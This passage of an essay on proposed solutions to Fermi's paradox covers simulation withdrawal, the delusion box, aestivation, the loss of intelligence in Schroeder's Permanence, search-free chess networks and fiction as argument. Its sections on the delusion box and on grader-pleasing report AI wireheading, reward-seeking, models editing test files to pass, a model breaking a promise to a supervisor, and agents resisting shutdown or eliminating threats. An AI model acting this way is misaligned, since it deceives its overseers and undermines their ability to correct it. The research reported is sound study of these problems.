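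Lem imagines a civilisation at the barrier as a player in a game against nature. It wins if it finds a way to get knowledge directly from nature without passing it through any brain, as evolution builds up information in genes. It loses if it gives up one field of research after another and becomes dangerously specialised. In a draw, which he calls "encystment", the civilisation builds "a world within a world" and goes on developing there, where no outside observer can see it.

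An encysted civilisation has exchanged a supply of information that it can't control for one that it can, and it need not be idle or addicted to anything. Lem describes three outcomes and doesn't claim that every civilisation would end up with a draw, so encystment alone can't explain a silent Galaxy. It is also unclear why too much information would make a civilisation withdraw from the universe, since people already ignore almost all published research without doing so.

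### Would people plug in?

A simulation can satisfy only some aims. It would suit the Prover, which only wants theorems, but not the Warden, whose forest is outside the simulation. Similarly, a machine might give someone the feeling of being loved, but it couldn't give her the love of her actual sister unless her sister entered the simulation too.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains and believe, for instance, that they were writing a great novel. Nozick expected readers to refuse to use it, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

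The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes how later work has undermined confidence in this argument. One problem is status quo bias, a preference for what we already have. People might turn down the machine because they don't want to give up their present lives, whether or not those lives are real.

To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door and apologises. He explains that your brain has been plugged into an experience machine and that your whole life so far has been a computer program, then asks whether you would like him to unplug you.

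De Brigard gave different groups of students different information about their real lives. When he told them nothing about those lives, 46% chose to stay in the machine. When he said they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87% stayed, and when he said they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did. When he said only that their real lives were nothing like the ones they knew, 59% stayed.

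Most of the students would have left in every version if they had cared about reality above everything else, and nearly all would have gone to Monaco if they had cared only about how good their experiences were. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may influence these choices, and notes that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But the students who stayed may also have wanted to keep their friends and families, which is a different motive from preferring what is familiar.

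For Fermi's paradox, the minority who choose reality over simulation matter more than the average response. Even when reality meant prison, 13% of the students chose it. The choice was hypothetical, and some would surely have changed their minds if they had faced a real prison. Still, a civilisation of people like these would split into those who entered the simulation and those who stayed out.

An advanced civilisation could improve on Nozick's experience machine by letting its members enter a simulation together, knowing what it was, and do real mathematics or write real novels there. That would remove many people's objections, but not those of people who care about something outside the simulation.

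### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) puts a machine in a similar position by giving it a delusion box, a device between an agent and the rest of the world that lets the agent replace its observations with anything it likes. The paper considers four agents, all modelled on the ideal agent AIXI, that differ in what counts as success.

- A reinforcement-learning agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, and the reward is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its input. It will set the box to show 1 all the time.
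- A goal-seeking agent succeeds when it observes a particular result, and the sooner the better. It will use the box if faking the result is quicker than achieving it.
- A prediction-seeking agent succeeds whenever it correctly predicts its next input. It will set the box to show something monotonous.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can. The box only returns what the agent put in, so the agent learns nothing from it and won't keep using it.

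Ring and Orseau also work out how sure a reinforcement-learning agent has to be that it has a delusion box. Let P be the probability that it does, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P, since it pays 1 if it works. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. It follows that the agent will use the box, at the latest, when

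P > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.5, the agent needs at most 67% confidence. If r is 0.9, this limit rises to 91% because an agent that is already doing well has less to gain.

An example with two greenhouse robots shows why it matters what an aim is about. The first robot is scored on the share of plants that its camera shows as healthy, and the second on the share that really are healthy. If they tend the plants, 80% will be healthy, and both robots will score 80%. If they use a delusion box instead, their cameras will show 100%, but neglect will leave only 10% healthy, so the first robot will score 100% and the second 10%.

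| | Tend the plants | Use the box |
|---|---|---|
| Score based on the camera picture | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Score based on the plants | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The robots may be equally intelligent and make the same predictions, but the first will use the box and the second won't. The second robot has to judge the box by what it expects to happen to the plants, not by what it would see afterwards. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends building agents this way, so that they value states of the world as their own model represents them. This only works if the model is accurate, but an agent with a bad model would also make more basic mistakes, such as taking a dangerous object for a harmless one.

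Even the first robot can't simply neglect the greenhouse. Suppose its owner will scrap it after ten days if the plants are dying, but will otherwise keep it for a hundred. The robot would earn 10 points in total from the box and 80 from tending the plants. It should keep tending them unless it can stop the owner from scrapping it.

Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion when they let the environment rewrite an agent's program. In one special case, the best reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It fakes its reward but keeps the rest of its input, so it can still watch for danger. Survival is harder for the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, because they have to replace everything they observe and so can't see their real surroundings. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might therefore find a safe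 state first, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. A civilisation that eliminated every threat before it withdrew might be easy to notice.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's answers and the training strengthens whatever scored well. They hope the model will learn to do the task, but it could learn to aim at the score instead, like the robot that cares only about its camera picture. Developers can't easily tell which has happened, because both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

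Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Then they gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

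The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in a program. The grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed much less.

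These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The method can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

Pleasing a grader is still very different from withdrawing into simulation. When o3 broke its promise, it was trying to finish a job in the outside world, and it had to pay attention to someone else's preferences. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that come closer to using a delusion box. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on programming tasks, and they had learned to pass the tests by editing the test files, which changes the measurement instead of the thing it measures. In one model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference on one question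 of style rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. In the other, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

So training on a score can make a model's behaviour depend more on the score than on what the score was meant to measure. Miller thinks our evolved taste for sugar is a similar case. But neither o3 nor the models that edited their tests set up a private world and stayed there, and these experiments gave them no opportunity to.

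### Everyone would have to go

Even if the pull towards simulation is strong everywhere, it would have to draw in nearly every civilisation to leave none outside. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that self-destruction would not be enough if it ended only 99% of civilisations, and the same is true of withdrawal. If 99% of a million civilisations have withdrawn, 10,000 are still outside. For an even chance that none is left, each can have at most about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of staying out.

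A few dissenters within one civilisation, such as the crew of a single starship, would also be enough. They could spread to all the stars the others didn't want.

One reply is that there may have been few civilisations. If there have been only three, and each had a 99% chance of withdrawing, there is a 97% chance that all of them did. But then the silence is mostly due to how rare civilisations are. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* argues that, given what scientists don't know about the origins of life and intelligence, it isn't at all unlikely that we are alone in the Galaxy.

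Another reply is that a civilisation could force everyone to withdraw. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that an old civilisation could leave machines to stop its own members and younger species from expanding. The machines could be small and hard to see, but they would have to reach every inhabited planet and be able to stop a starship, so their makers would still have to colonise the Galaxy.

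### Power, repairs and heat

Minds in a simulation still depend on hardware in the ordinary world. That hardware needs power, its parts wear out, and comets and neighbours could still damage it. It also turns nearly all the energy it uses into heat. A civilisation that ran its simulation on the entire output of a star like the Sun, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, would have to radiate the same amount, probably as infrared light. More efficient computers would let it do more computation with that energy but wouldn't reduce the heat.

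A modest simulation would be much harder to find. One that used 10 billion watts, as much as a few large power stations, would be too faint to detect next to its star. Whether withdrawal is visible therefore depends on how much computing a mind wants, and many goals give a mind some reason to want more. Smart's black holes might help hide the heat from that computing. Sandberg and colleagues note that very large black holes are at present colder than the radiation that fills space, so a civilisation could dump its heat into one instead of radiating it into space.

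### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues suggest instead that a civilisation devoted to computing might be quiet because it is waiting. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

Their argument begins with Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit of information, such as an error in a computer's memory, uses at least kT ln 2 joules of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings in degrees above absolute zero and k is a constant of nature, about 1.4 × 10⁻²³. Some computing needs no erasure, but every computer eventually makes errors and has to erase them. Space is now at about 2.7 degrees, so a joule is enough for at most 4 × 10²² erasures. As the universe expands it will cool, and in a little over a trillion years it will settle at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A joule will then be enough for at most 4 × 10⁵² erasures,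 10³⁰ times as many. So it seems that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should gather its resources and stay dormant until the universe has cooled.

Sandberg and colleagues also work out what astronomers might see. Stars turn less than a thousandth of their mass into light, so a sleeping civilisation might let them burn. But galaxies permanently lose matter when they collide. To save as much mass and energy as possible, a civilisation might move galaxies out of each other's way, which could take as much power as 500 trillion Suns. Astronomers would notice that, and they have seen nothing like it.

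Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a mistake in the argument for waiting. The calculation assumes that a computer must expel its disorder into cold space, but it could instead move the disorder into any of the many things in the universe that are not yet as disordered as they could be. For example, a civilisation could run an engine between a hot object and a cooler one, use it to power the erasures, and put the disorder into the cooler object.

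We can think of these objects as blank notebooks. A civilisation clears a page of mistakes from its memory by copying the page into a notebook. This uses up one blank page at any temperature, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting for its surroundings to cool. It has a reason to wait only after it has filled every notebook it can reach, which in physical terms means that all the matter within reach has come to the same temperature.

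At that point, patience does pay. In Bennett and colleagues' model, the number of erasures that a store of warm matter can still power is proportional to

x − 1 − ln x,

where x is the store's temperature divided by the temperature of space. Suppose the store is at 100 degrees and space cools from 50 degrees to 1. A civilisation that starts at once has x = 2 and gets 0.31 units of erasure, and it gains almost nothing more by carrying on as space cools. A civilisation that waits has x = 100 and gets 94 units, about 300 times as many. Even then, it could first trap some of today's radiation in large boxes and use that as another store, as long as it could still find matter to build the boxes.

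Bennett and colleagues warn that their model leaves out much of the real universe, including the limited number of particles of light available to carry away a civilisation's heat. But their objection doesn't depend on what the computing is for, and they say it applies equally to a civilisation that wants to make galaxy-scale art. Such a civilisation has a reason to control as much matter as it can before it settles down, including cold matter that seems useless. So even a mind that cared only about its simulation might first spread across the Galaxy, and we would have to explain why we see no sign of that.

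## Would an advanced species lose its intelligence?

In Karl Schroeder's novel *Permanence* (2002), people have searched the Galaxy for centuries without finding a living civilisation like their own. Many species once travelled between the stars, some of them for millions of years. None stayed self-aware for its whole history, and some left descendants that live without tools, culture or records. If this usually happens, civilisations could vanish from view without having destroyed themselves, withdrawn into simulations or decided not to communicate.

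### The argument of *Permanence*

Ćirković calls the reasoning behind the novel adaptationist, because it relies on the view that natural selection explains most traits of living things.

1. Intelligence is an adaptation like any other, so a species keeps it only while it helps its members leave descendants.
2. Technology makes life safer and more predictable, which removes the pressures that made intelligence worth having.
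3. Whatever a species fully masters becomes instinctive, so its members can eventually keep their technology running without thinking about it.
4. Technology breaks down sooner or later, and descendants that suit their surroundings without it then replace the generalists that depend on it.

Schroeder illustrates the last step with crocodiles, which only have to swim and eat to live in a swamp. People could move in by draining the swamp or building underwater houses, but they would have to maintain the drainage or the houses through every war, revolt and breakdown for thousands or millions of years.

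One alien civilisation in the novel, the builders of Dis, learned what had happened to earlier species and tried to avoid it, but fitter descendants still replaced them on all their worlds. Intelligent beings could easily have taken any of those worlds back, but they would eventually have lost it again. Astronomers usually assume that a species that evolves quickly will become powerful early, but Ćirković notes that on Schroeder's account it will also decline early.

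The first premise is plausible. Fish that live in dark caves have repeatedly lost their eyes, and a human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. A species probably wouldn't keep an organ that uses so much energy for millions of years after it stopped being useful. The other premises are more doubtful, and they don't all concern the same ability.

### What exactly would disappear?

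Schroeder's characters mostly talk about losing consciousness. They say it evolved to help species deal with unforeseen situations, which sounds more like intelligence. Their evidence is that we walk and throw things without thinking about it, but this only shows that we can do these things without deliberating. A tennis player returning a fast serve doesn't work out the ball's path step by step, but she still consciously sees the ball.

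If the first two premises are right, an advanced species would lose general intelligence, because it uses a lot of resources and no longer brings enough benefit to justify them. The species would also lose consciousness only if consciousness can't exist without intelligence or uses resources of its own. If the third premise is right, the species would stop deliberating about whatever it has mastered, which would free its intelligence for other problems, just as a pianist who no longer has to think about her fingers can think about the music. If the fourth is right, the species would lose anything its descendants can live without, which might include physics but probably not pain.

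Only the loss of technology would help explain Fermi's paradox. A species that ran its starships by instinct could still fill the Galaxy, as the unconscious aliens in *Blindsight* might. The third premise therefore can't explain the paradox unless the fourth is also true.

The idea that mastery becomes instinct also combines two processes. Practice can turn a person's deliberate skill into a habit, but her children have to learn it themselves. Evolution can build a skill into the genes, but only if those born with more of it leave more descendants over many generations. If everyone can learn the skill well enough, being born with it is hardly an advantage. *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, a review by the biologist Tadeusz Kawecki, describes a fruit fly experiment in which learning sped up genetic change in some circumstances and slowed it in others. Quantum mechanics is therefore unlikely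 to become an instinct just because a species has understood it for a long time.

### Three other ways to stop thinking

In Bruce Sterling's story "Swarm" (1982), two people study a hive of alien creatures inside an asteroid. The creatures dig, fight and feed each other by instinct, and none of them seems intelligent. When the visitors become a threat, the hive grows an intelligent member to deal with them. This member explains that the hive produces intelligent members only when it needs them.

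The hive avoids the burden of constant intelligence but can still produce it when needed, much as our bodies mass-produce a particular antibody only after an infection. But something unintelligent has to recognise when the hive needs intelligence, and it might not recognise a danger unlike any in the hive's past until it was too late.

The palaeontologist David Raup suggested in 1987 that animals on other planets might evolve the ability to communicate by radio. Their signals could last much longer than those of a civilisation, which keeps changing its technology. Ćirković links this to Schroeder, because if evolution can produce radio without thought, it might produce other things that we consider technology. But a Galaxy full of radio animals should be noisier, so Raup's idea helps resolve Fermi's paradox only if we can't hear them. We probably couldn't, because an animal the size of a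 person runs on about 100 watts, far less than a television transmitter uses.

The astrophysicist Vladimir Lipunov, drawing on a story by Vladimir Khlumov, proposed a way for a civilisation to lose its intelligence without natural selection. If a finite amount of information describes the whole world, a civilisation will eventually process all of it. With no questions left, its intelligence will stop working. Something similar happens to the Transmuters in Greg Egan's *Diaspora*. After seeing everything they wanted to see in at least six universes, they think about it for 200 trillion ticks of their clock and then stop, because they have nothing more to do.

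Whether a species runs out of things it wants to do, as the Transmuters do, depends on its aims. The Prover, the imaginary mind that wants to prove as many theorems as possible, never would. *Adaptationism Fails to Resolve Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov, 2005) cites Kurt Gödel's work as evidence that knowledge has no limit. Gödel proved that any consistent list of axioms that covers arithmetic, and that a computer could write out, leaves some truth about numbers unproved. If we add that truth as a new axiom, the longer list still leaves another truth unproved.

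This is a good reply to Lipunov but a weaker one to Schroeder, since natural selection won't preserve a talent for proving theorems unless it helps someone leave descendants. A better reply to both is that a mind can know all the rules and still have problems to solve. The rules of chess fit on a page, but players constantly have to find good moves in positions nobody has seen before.

### When learning pays

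In Schroeder's universe, intelligence matters no more than the colour of a butterfly's wings. Ćirković and colleagues object that intelligence differs from other traits because it allows a species to cope when conditions change. If so, it should last as long as conditions keep changing in ways that matter. Biologists have tested a simple version of this idea on insects.

Suppose that flies can lay their eggs on either of two fruits, and that only one of them is good for the young in each generation. A fly can follow an inherited preference for the fruit that is usually best, and be right with probability f. Or it can rely on its own experience and be right with probability r. Learning pays if

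r − f > c,

where c is the cost of being able to learn, measured on the same scale. If experience is right 90% of the time and the same fruit is best in 70% of generations, learning is worth up to 20 percentage points. If the same fruit is best in 95% of generations, the fly should ignore its experience.

Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, let fruit flies evolve under different combinations of how reliable experience was and how constant the best action was. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009) reports that after 30 generations, the two conditions together had determined where learning evolved. In a second experiment, which lasted 40 generations, flies became better at learning about smells where smells were reliable, and about colours where colours were.

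So selection can replace learning with inherited responses, as Schroeder's argument requires, if the best action stays the same for long enough. But technology doesn't necessarily keep it the same. Heating makes winters more predictable, but frequent inventions mean that what worked for parents may not work for their children. The second premise fits a civilisation whose technology has stopped changing, and Schroeder would have to explain why this would happen to every civilisation.

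Members of a technological species would also still compete with each other. Male fruit flies normally fight each other for mates. When Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki forced them into monogamy, the flies became worse at learning after a few dozen generations, as The New York Times (2014) reported. This supports Schroeder's view that a species can lose some of its mental ability when a pressure disappears. But the pressure here was competition for mates, which technology wouldn't remove.

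### What learning costs

If intelligence does little to reduce survival or reproduction, a species may keep it long after it stops being useful. Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, studied a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in the pupae of flies. They let wasps feed for an hour on blue or yellow paper and released them a day later in a maze with blue on one side and yellow on the other. In four populations they bred from females that had learned quickly, and in four others they chose females at random. After ten generations, the selected wasps picked the right colour about 67% of the time, up from 62%.

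The researchers then checked whether better learning came with disadvantages. The better learners had as much body fat as the others, grew to the same size and produced as many offspring. Their death rate was 22% higher, but this could easily have been chance, since the plausible range ran from 12% lower to 69% higher.

Next, the researchers stopped selecting some of the wasps and selected others only once every six or seven generations. After 22 generations, the wasps no longer being selected still chose correctly about 8 percentage points more often than the control group, and those selected occasionally did so about 12 points more often. Liefting and colleagues take the gradual loss as a sign that fast learning is a slight disadvantage.

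A species might therefore keep an ability it needs only occasionally. But 22 human generations last about 600 years, so even a much slower decline could be complete within the millions of years Schroeder has in mind.

Intelligence seems to have greater drawbacks for other animals. *The quick are the dead* mentions that guppies that researchers bred for large brains tended to have fewer young, though they survived better among predators. The study itself found that pheasants that were slow to unlearn an association lived longer in the wild. All these experiments concern fairly simple abilities, so we can't infer from them how quickly a species would lose the ability to do physics.

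### Grandmaster chess without search

Chess provides a test of the claim that mastery becomes instinct. A chess program can search by trying out moves and replies before it chooses, or it can judge the possible moves without playing any of them out.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used a chess program that searches ahead to train one that doesn't. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a leading chess program, evaluate each legal move for a twentieth of a second. They then trained a neural network on the resulting evaluations, about 15 billion in total. To play, the network scores every legal move and picks the best.

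In fast online games against people, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only about 1% of the starting positions had appeared in its training, so it can't have just memorised the answers. Later networks have confirmed that this is possible. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one that recognises fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that another, from the Leela Chess Zero project, playing without search, won all five of its games against a player rated above 2100.

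A skill that once took deliberation can therefore become something like a reflex. But Stockfish first had to do that deliberation, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one computer. The reflex may also contain some deliberation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) builds on work by Jenner and colleagues, who altered a chess network's internal states and found that it uses information about later moves to choose the next one. In some positions, the network's learned habits override this look-ahead.

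### What search still adds

Search still makes a big difference against strong programs. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, the best version of Leela without search was rated 2418, compared with 2858 with search. A player 440 points weaker can expect to score only about 7%, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A civilisation that gave up deliberation might similarly do well until it met a rival that still deliberated.

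The network that learned from Stockfish also had trouble finishing games that it had nearly won. It might rate a forced checkmate in three moves and another in five as certain wins. Because it had no memory of its earlier moves, it could keep switching between the two plans and never complete either. Ruoss and colleagues solved this by consulting Stockfish whenever the network rated all of its top five moves as more than 99% certain to win. The network resembled the hive in "Swarm", which acts by instinct and calls on a deliberate thinker when it needs one, except that people had to work out when the network needed Stockfish.

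In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar but weaker network and tested it on unfamiliar forms of chess against five weakened versions of Stockfish, all of which use search.

| Game | What is unfamiliar | Network's place out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | Very little | 3rd |
| Chess960 | The pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order | 5th |
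| Horde | White has 36 pawns and no king | 6th |

About 96% of the network's moves in the chess variant Horde were legal, so it had learned more than a set of familiar positions. Its online rating was about the same in Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, as in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also depend on memorised openings and patterns, so the shuffling makes the game harder for them too. Stockfish searches the same way wherever the pieces start.

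A stronger network might have adapted better, but the best programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search, on a different scale from the ratings above. Schroeder seems right that a species could run most of its technology by instinct, but it would do worst in the unforeseen situations that his characters say consciousness is for.

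### Safeguards, disasters and a double standard

Ćirković and colleagues argue that a civilisation could protect itself against decline with several layers of safeguards, each of which takes over when the others fail. Suppose there are five, each out of order 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all five will be out of order at once for only about five weeks in a billion years.

But the safeguards wouldn't be independent if the same people maintained them all. If those people's descendants became less able or less willing to do the work, all the safeguards would weaken at once. However, such a decline would be slow, so earlier generations would have plenty of time to notice it. The builders of Dis did notice, and Schroeder needs a reason why every attempt to stop it would fail. He has humans set up an institute to guide other species towards sentience, so he accepts that deliberate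 planning can affect evolution.

Ćirković and colleagues also point out that adaptation doesn't explain mass extinctions well, since luck may matter more than good genes in a sudden catastrophe. They discuss a proposal by the astrophysicist James Annis that gamma-ray bursts, enormous explosions in space, used to wipe out complex life across much of the Galaxy. As the bursts became rarer, intelligent species would have had time to develop, perhaps only recently. This would explain the silence without any loss of intelligence, but having a rival explanation doesn't show that Schroeder's is flawed.

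Catastrophes are too rare to maintain a species' intelligence, even though instinct can't prepare a species for them. Earth has had only five major mass extinctions in about 540 million years, or roughly one every hundred million years, and without selection in between, a species would lose its intelligence in one million years. Advanced intelligence also isn't necessary to survive a catastrophe, since relatives of crocodiles survived the extinction that killed the large dinosaurs.

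Ćirković and colleagues accuse biologists of a double standard if they accept Schroeder's explanation but also think that intelligence evolved on Earth by a fluke. If intelligence depends on rare accidents, we are probably alone, which would explain the silence. If evolution often produces intelligence, chance matters less than these biologists say. Schroeder avoids this criticism because intelligence in his novel evolves often and then disappears. But it could then evolve again among the descendants of a fallen civilisation, so it would have to disappear every time.

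### How long can a missing civilisation have lasted?

A civilisation that we can't see today either hasn't arisen yet or has already declined. Let P be the age of its planet. Let R be the time from the planet's formation until the civilisation becomes visible from far away, and let V be the time it stays visible. Then we won't see it if

R > P or R + V < P.

On Earth, R is about 4.5 billion years if we assume that we are about to become visible. On an Earth-like planet with the average age of 6.4 billion years, a civilisation that developed at the same speed would have become visible 1.9 billion years ago, so V must be less than that. On a planet only 10 million years older than Earth, V must be less than 10 million years.

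Ćirković and colleagues state the first of these two conditions correctly but reverse the inequality in the second. Their version amounts to R + V ≥ P, which means that the civilisation has not finished declining. A civilisation at its height today would meet this condition, while one that disappeared a billion years ago would not.

They then apply the condition to the earliest planets and conclude that a civilisation's rise and decline must together take at least 3.7 billion years. This doesn't follow from their own dates. They say that the first Earth-like planets formed 9.3 billion years ago, so on those planets the rise and decline must together take less than 9.3 billion years. The figure of 3.7 billion may come from subtracting 9.3 billion from 13 billion years, a common estimate of the Galaxy's age, but that would give the time before the first such planets formed instead of the time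 since.

A single old civilisation can easily meet the corrected condition, but Schroeder's explanation works only if nearly all of them do. Suppose 1,000 civilisations have arisen at a steady rate over the past 5 billion years, or one every 5 million years. If each stays visible for 100 million years, we should see about 20 of them now, but if each stays visible for only 1 million, we would have only about a one in five chance of seeing any. Some of Schroeder's species travel between the stars for millions of years. That is about as long as his explanation allows and, by the fastest estimates of colonisation, long enough to colonise the Galaxy.

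V also has to include the time a civilisation's works survive after it is gone. Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a Dyson shell, a vast array of collectors that captures most of a star's light and gives off heat. They expect a shell to outlast its builders, as the Pyramids have. Searches near the Sun have found none, which is a strong objection if many civilisations build them. But the shells may not last, because a swarm of separate collectors would probably need steering to avoid collisions.

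Schroeder's species also leave living descendants on the worlds they settle. All known life on Earth shares a common ancestor that lived billions of years ago. If anyone has settled here since then, biologists have found none of their descendants.

### Minds that choose their successors

Natural selection might have much less influence on machines that design their own successors. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury expect advanced civilisations to move from Darwinian evolution to deliberate change. They adopt the historian Steven Dick's principle that a culture will improve its intelligence as far as it can.

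A mind that can copy itself exactly could record its original abilities, test each successor against that record and reject any that had become less capable. Its aims would determine whether it wanted to do this. The Prover would want its successors to be as intelligent as possible. The Warden, which only wants its forest to stay as it is, might settle for successors that can put out fires and repair themselves.

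Natural selection could also return. It only requires copies that differ, pass on their differences and multiply at different rates. Suppose that one copy in a million drops its general reasoning, which takes a lot of computation, and can therefore multiply 1% faster in each generation. After about 1,400 generations, its descendants would be as numerous as all the others combined, and software could reproduce that many times quickly. The other copies could prevent this by checking every new copy for changes and denying resources to those that fail, but this would be hard to enforce between colonies many light years apart.

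Designed minds could save the energy that intelligence uses without losing their intelligence. A civilisation could run its machines on trained reflexes and store a complete reasoning mind to start up when the reflexes fail, much like the hive in "Swarm". An animal has to feed its brain even when it doesn't need to think, but a stored mind uses almost no energy, so a civilisation would gain little by deleting it.

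## What fiction and thought experiments can show

Writers can use fictional examples, such as Bruce Sterling's hive, the fallen civilisations of *Permanence* and the scramblers in *Blindsight*, to show that a combination of traits is conceivable, to bring out an unnoticed assumption, or to propose a hypothesis. But a story can't be evidence that the hypothesis is true, because its author decided what would happen.

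### Stories as arguments

Ned Block's thought experiment is a very short story about a machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply. It shows that good conversation without reasoning is conceivable, which refutes the claim that it is logically impossible. The novel *Blindsight* might refute the same claim about intelligence without consciousness, if its description of the alien scramblers is coherent.

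Being able to follow a story doesn't prove that it is coherent. The philosopher Tamar Gendler wrote one in which mathematicians prove that every even number is the sum of two primes, and God punishes their arrogance by decreeing that 12 is no longer the sum of two primes. Readers can follow this even though 12 must be the sum of 5 and 7, which are both prime. Similarly, being able to follow *Blindsight* doesn't prove that an unconscious creature could model itself as well as a scrambler must.

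The philosopher of science John Norton holds that a thought experiment is just an argument with picturesque details, and is worth no more than the argument it contains. For instance, Galileo asked his readers to suppose that heavier stones fall faster, so that a large stone falls at a speed of 8 and a small one at 4. If we tie them together, the small stone should hold the large one back, so the pair should fall at less than 8. But the pair weighs more than the large stone alone, so it should also fall at more than 8. The pair can't do both, so the supposition must be false.

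Writing this out as an argument shows that it assumes speed depends only on weight. In air, speed also depends on shape, which is why a feather falls more slowly than a coin. Norton adds that people have devised pairs of thought experiments with opposite conclusions. At least one of each pair must be misleading, and we can find out which only by examining the arguments.

In *The Epistemic Value of Speculative Fiction* (2015), Johan De Smedt and Helen De Cruz argue that novels and thought experiments both rely on our ability to imagine situations we aren't in, but that a novel also draws readers in and stirs their emotions. Its length and seemingly irrelevant details help readers judge what a philosophical idea would lead to. Norton could accept most of this, because he is concerned with what a thought experiment can justify, while they are mainly concerned with what it helps us notice.

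The science writer Michael Chorost had a contract for a non-fiction book about how to talk to aliens, but he found the invented scenes the most interesting parts, so he returned the advance and spent eight years on a novel. His aliens are insect colonies that each think as a single mind and control several dozen mammals, which roam as the colony's "hands". The hands have minds of their own and sometimes disagree with their colony, so the colonies' grammar has to mark whether a speaker is addressing a whole or a part. A human visitor looks like a part but talks like a whole, and the colonies can't decide which she is.

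In his account of translation, Davidson assumes that we know who the speaker is, but with a hive we might not. This is a gap in the theory whether or not any such hives exist.

### From a novel to an inequality

Schroeder's novel *Permanence* (2002) is a good case for separating what fiction contributes from what only analysis can add, because we can follow its idea into scientific journals. One book published that year listed fifty solutions to Fermi's paradox, but Ćirković thought Schroeder had found a new one, that species evolve intelligence and later lose it.

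Schroeder reached this idea by questioning the belief that consciousness is a basic feature of complex thinking beings and that reason would unite us with other species at our level. One of his characters calls this belief "providential". Ćirković thinks that most people who search for alien signals still assume something like it. The novel's crocodiles also make the proposed mechanism easy to grasp.

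The same character reports that no species the researchers studied had stayed self-aware for its whole history. In the novel, this finding comes from centuries of fieldwork, but Schroeder made it up, so we can't use it as evidence. We can still test the mechanism the novel describes.

Anders Sandberg told Ćirković about the novel in July 2003, and Ćirković's essay appeared in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* in 2005. The essay called the story's reasoning adaptationist, which connected the novel to an old debate about how much natural selection explains and let Ćirković borrow objections from that debate.

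Explaining a species' extinction by saying it was badly adapted can be circular. In a cartoon from 1830, an ichthyosaur professor lectures other ichthyosaurs, which are extinct sea reptiles, on a fossil human skull. Ćirković points out that they could take our extinction as proof that we were badly adapted. Biologists often have no better evidence about species that died out long ago. The novel is open to the same objection, because it describes the creatures that replaced the builders of Dis as fitter, and the main sign of their fitness is that they replaced the builders.

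Later in 2005, Ćirković and colleagues argued against the idea. They noted that it resembles orthogenesis, an abandoned theory that animal lineages mature, age and die much as individuals do. Part of their inequality for the rise and decline of civilisations was the wrong way round, but because they wrote it down, readers can find and correct the mistake. Schroeder needed a few fallen civilisations for his plot, so he never had to work out whether nearly all civilisations would fall the same way.

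Pierucci and colleagues also began with fiction. They drew on *Solaris* and on Jorge Luis Borges's invented encyclopedia, which sorts animals into groups such as those that belong to the emperor and those that look like flies from a distance. These works gave them the idea that another mind might classify things in ways that make no sense to us. They developed their own method for finding such a classification inside a language model.

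### People in disguise

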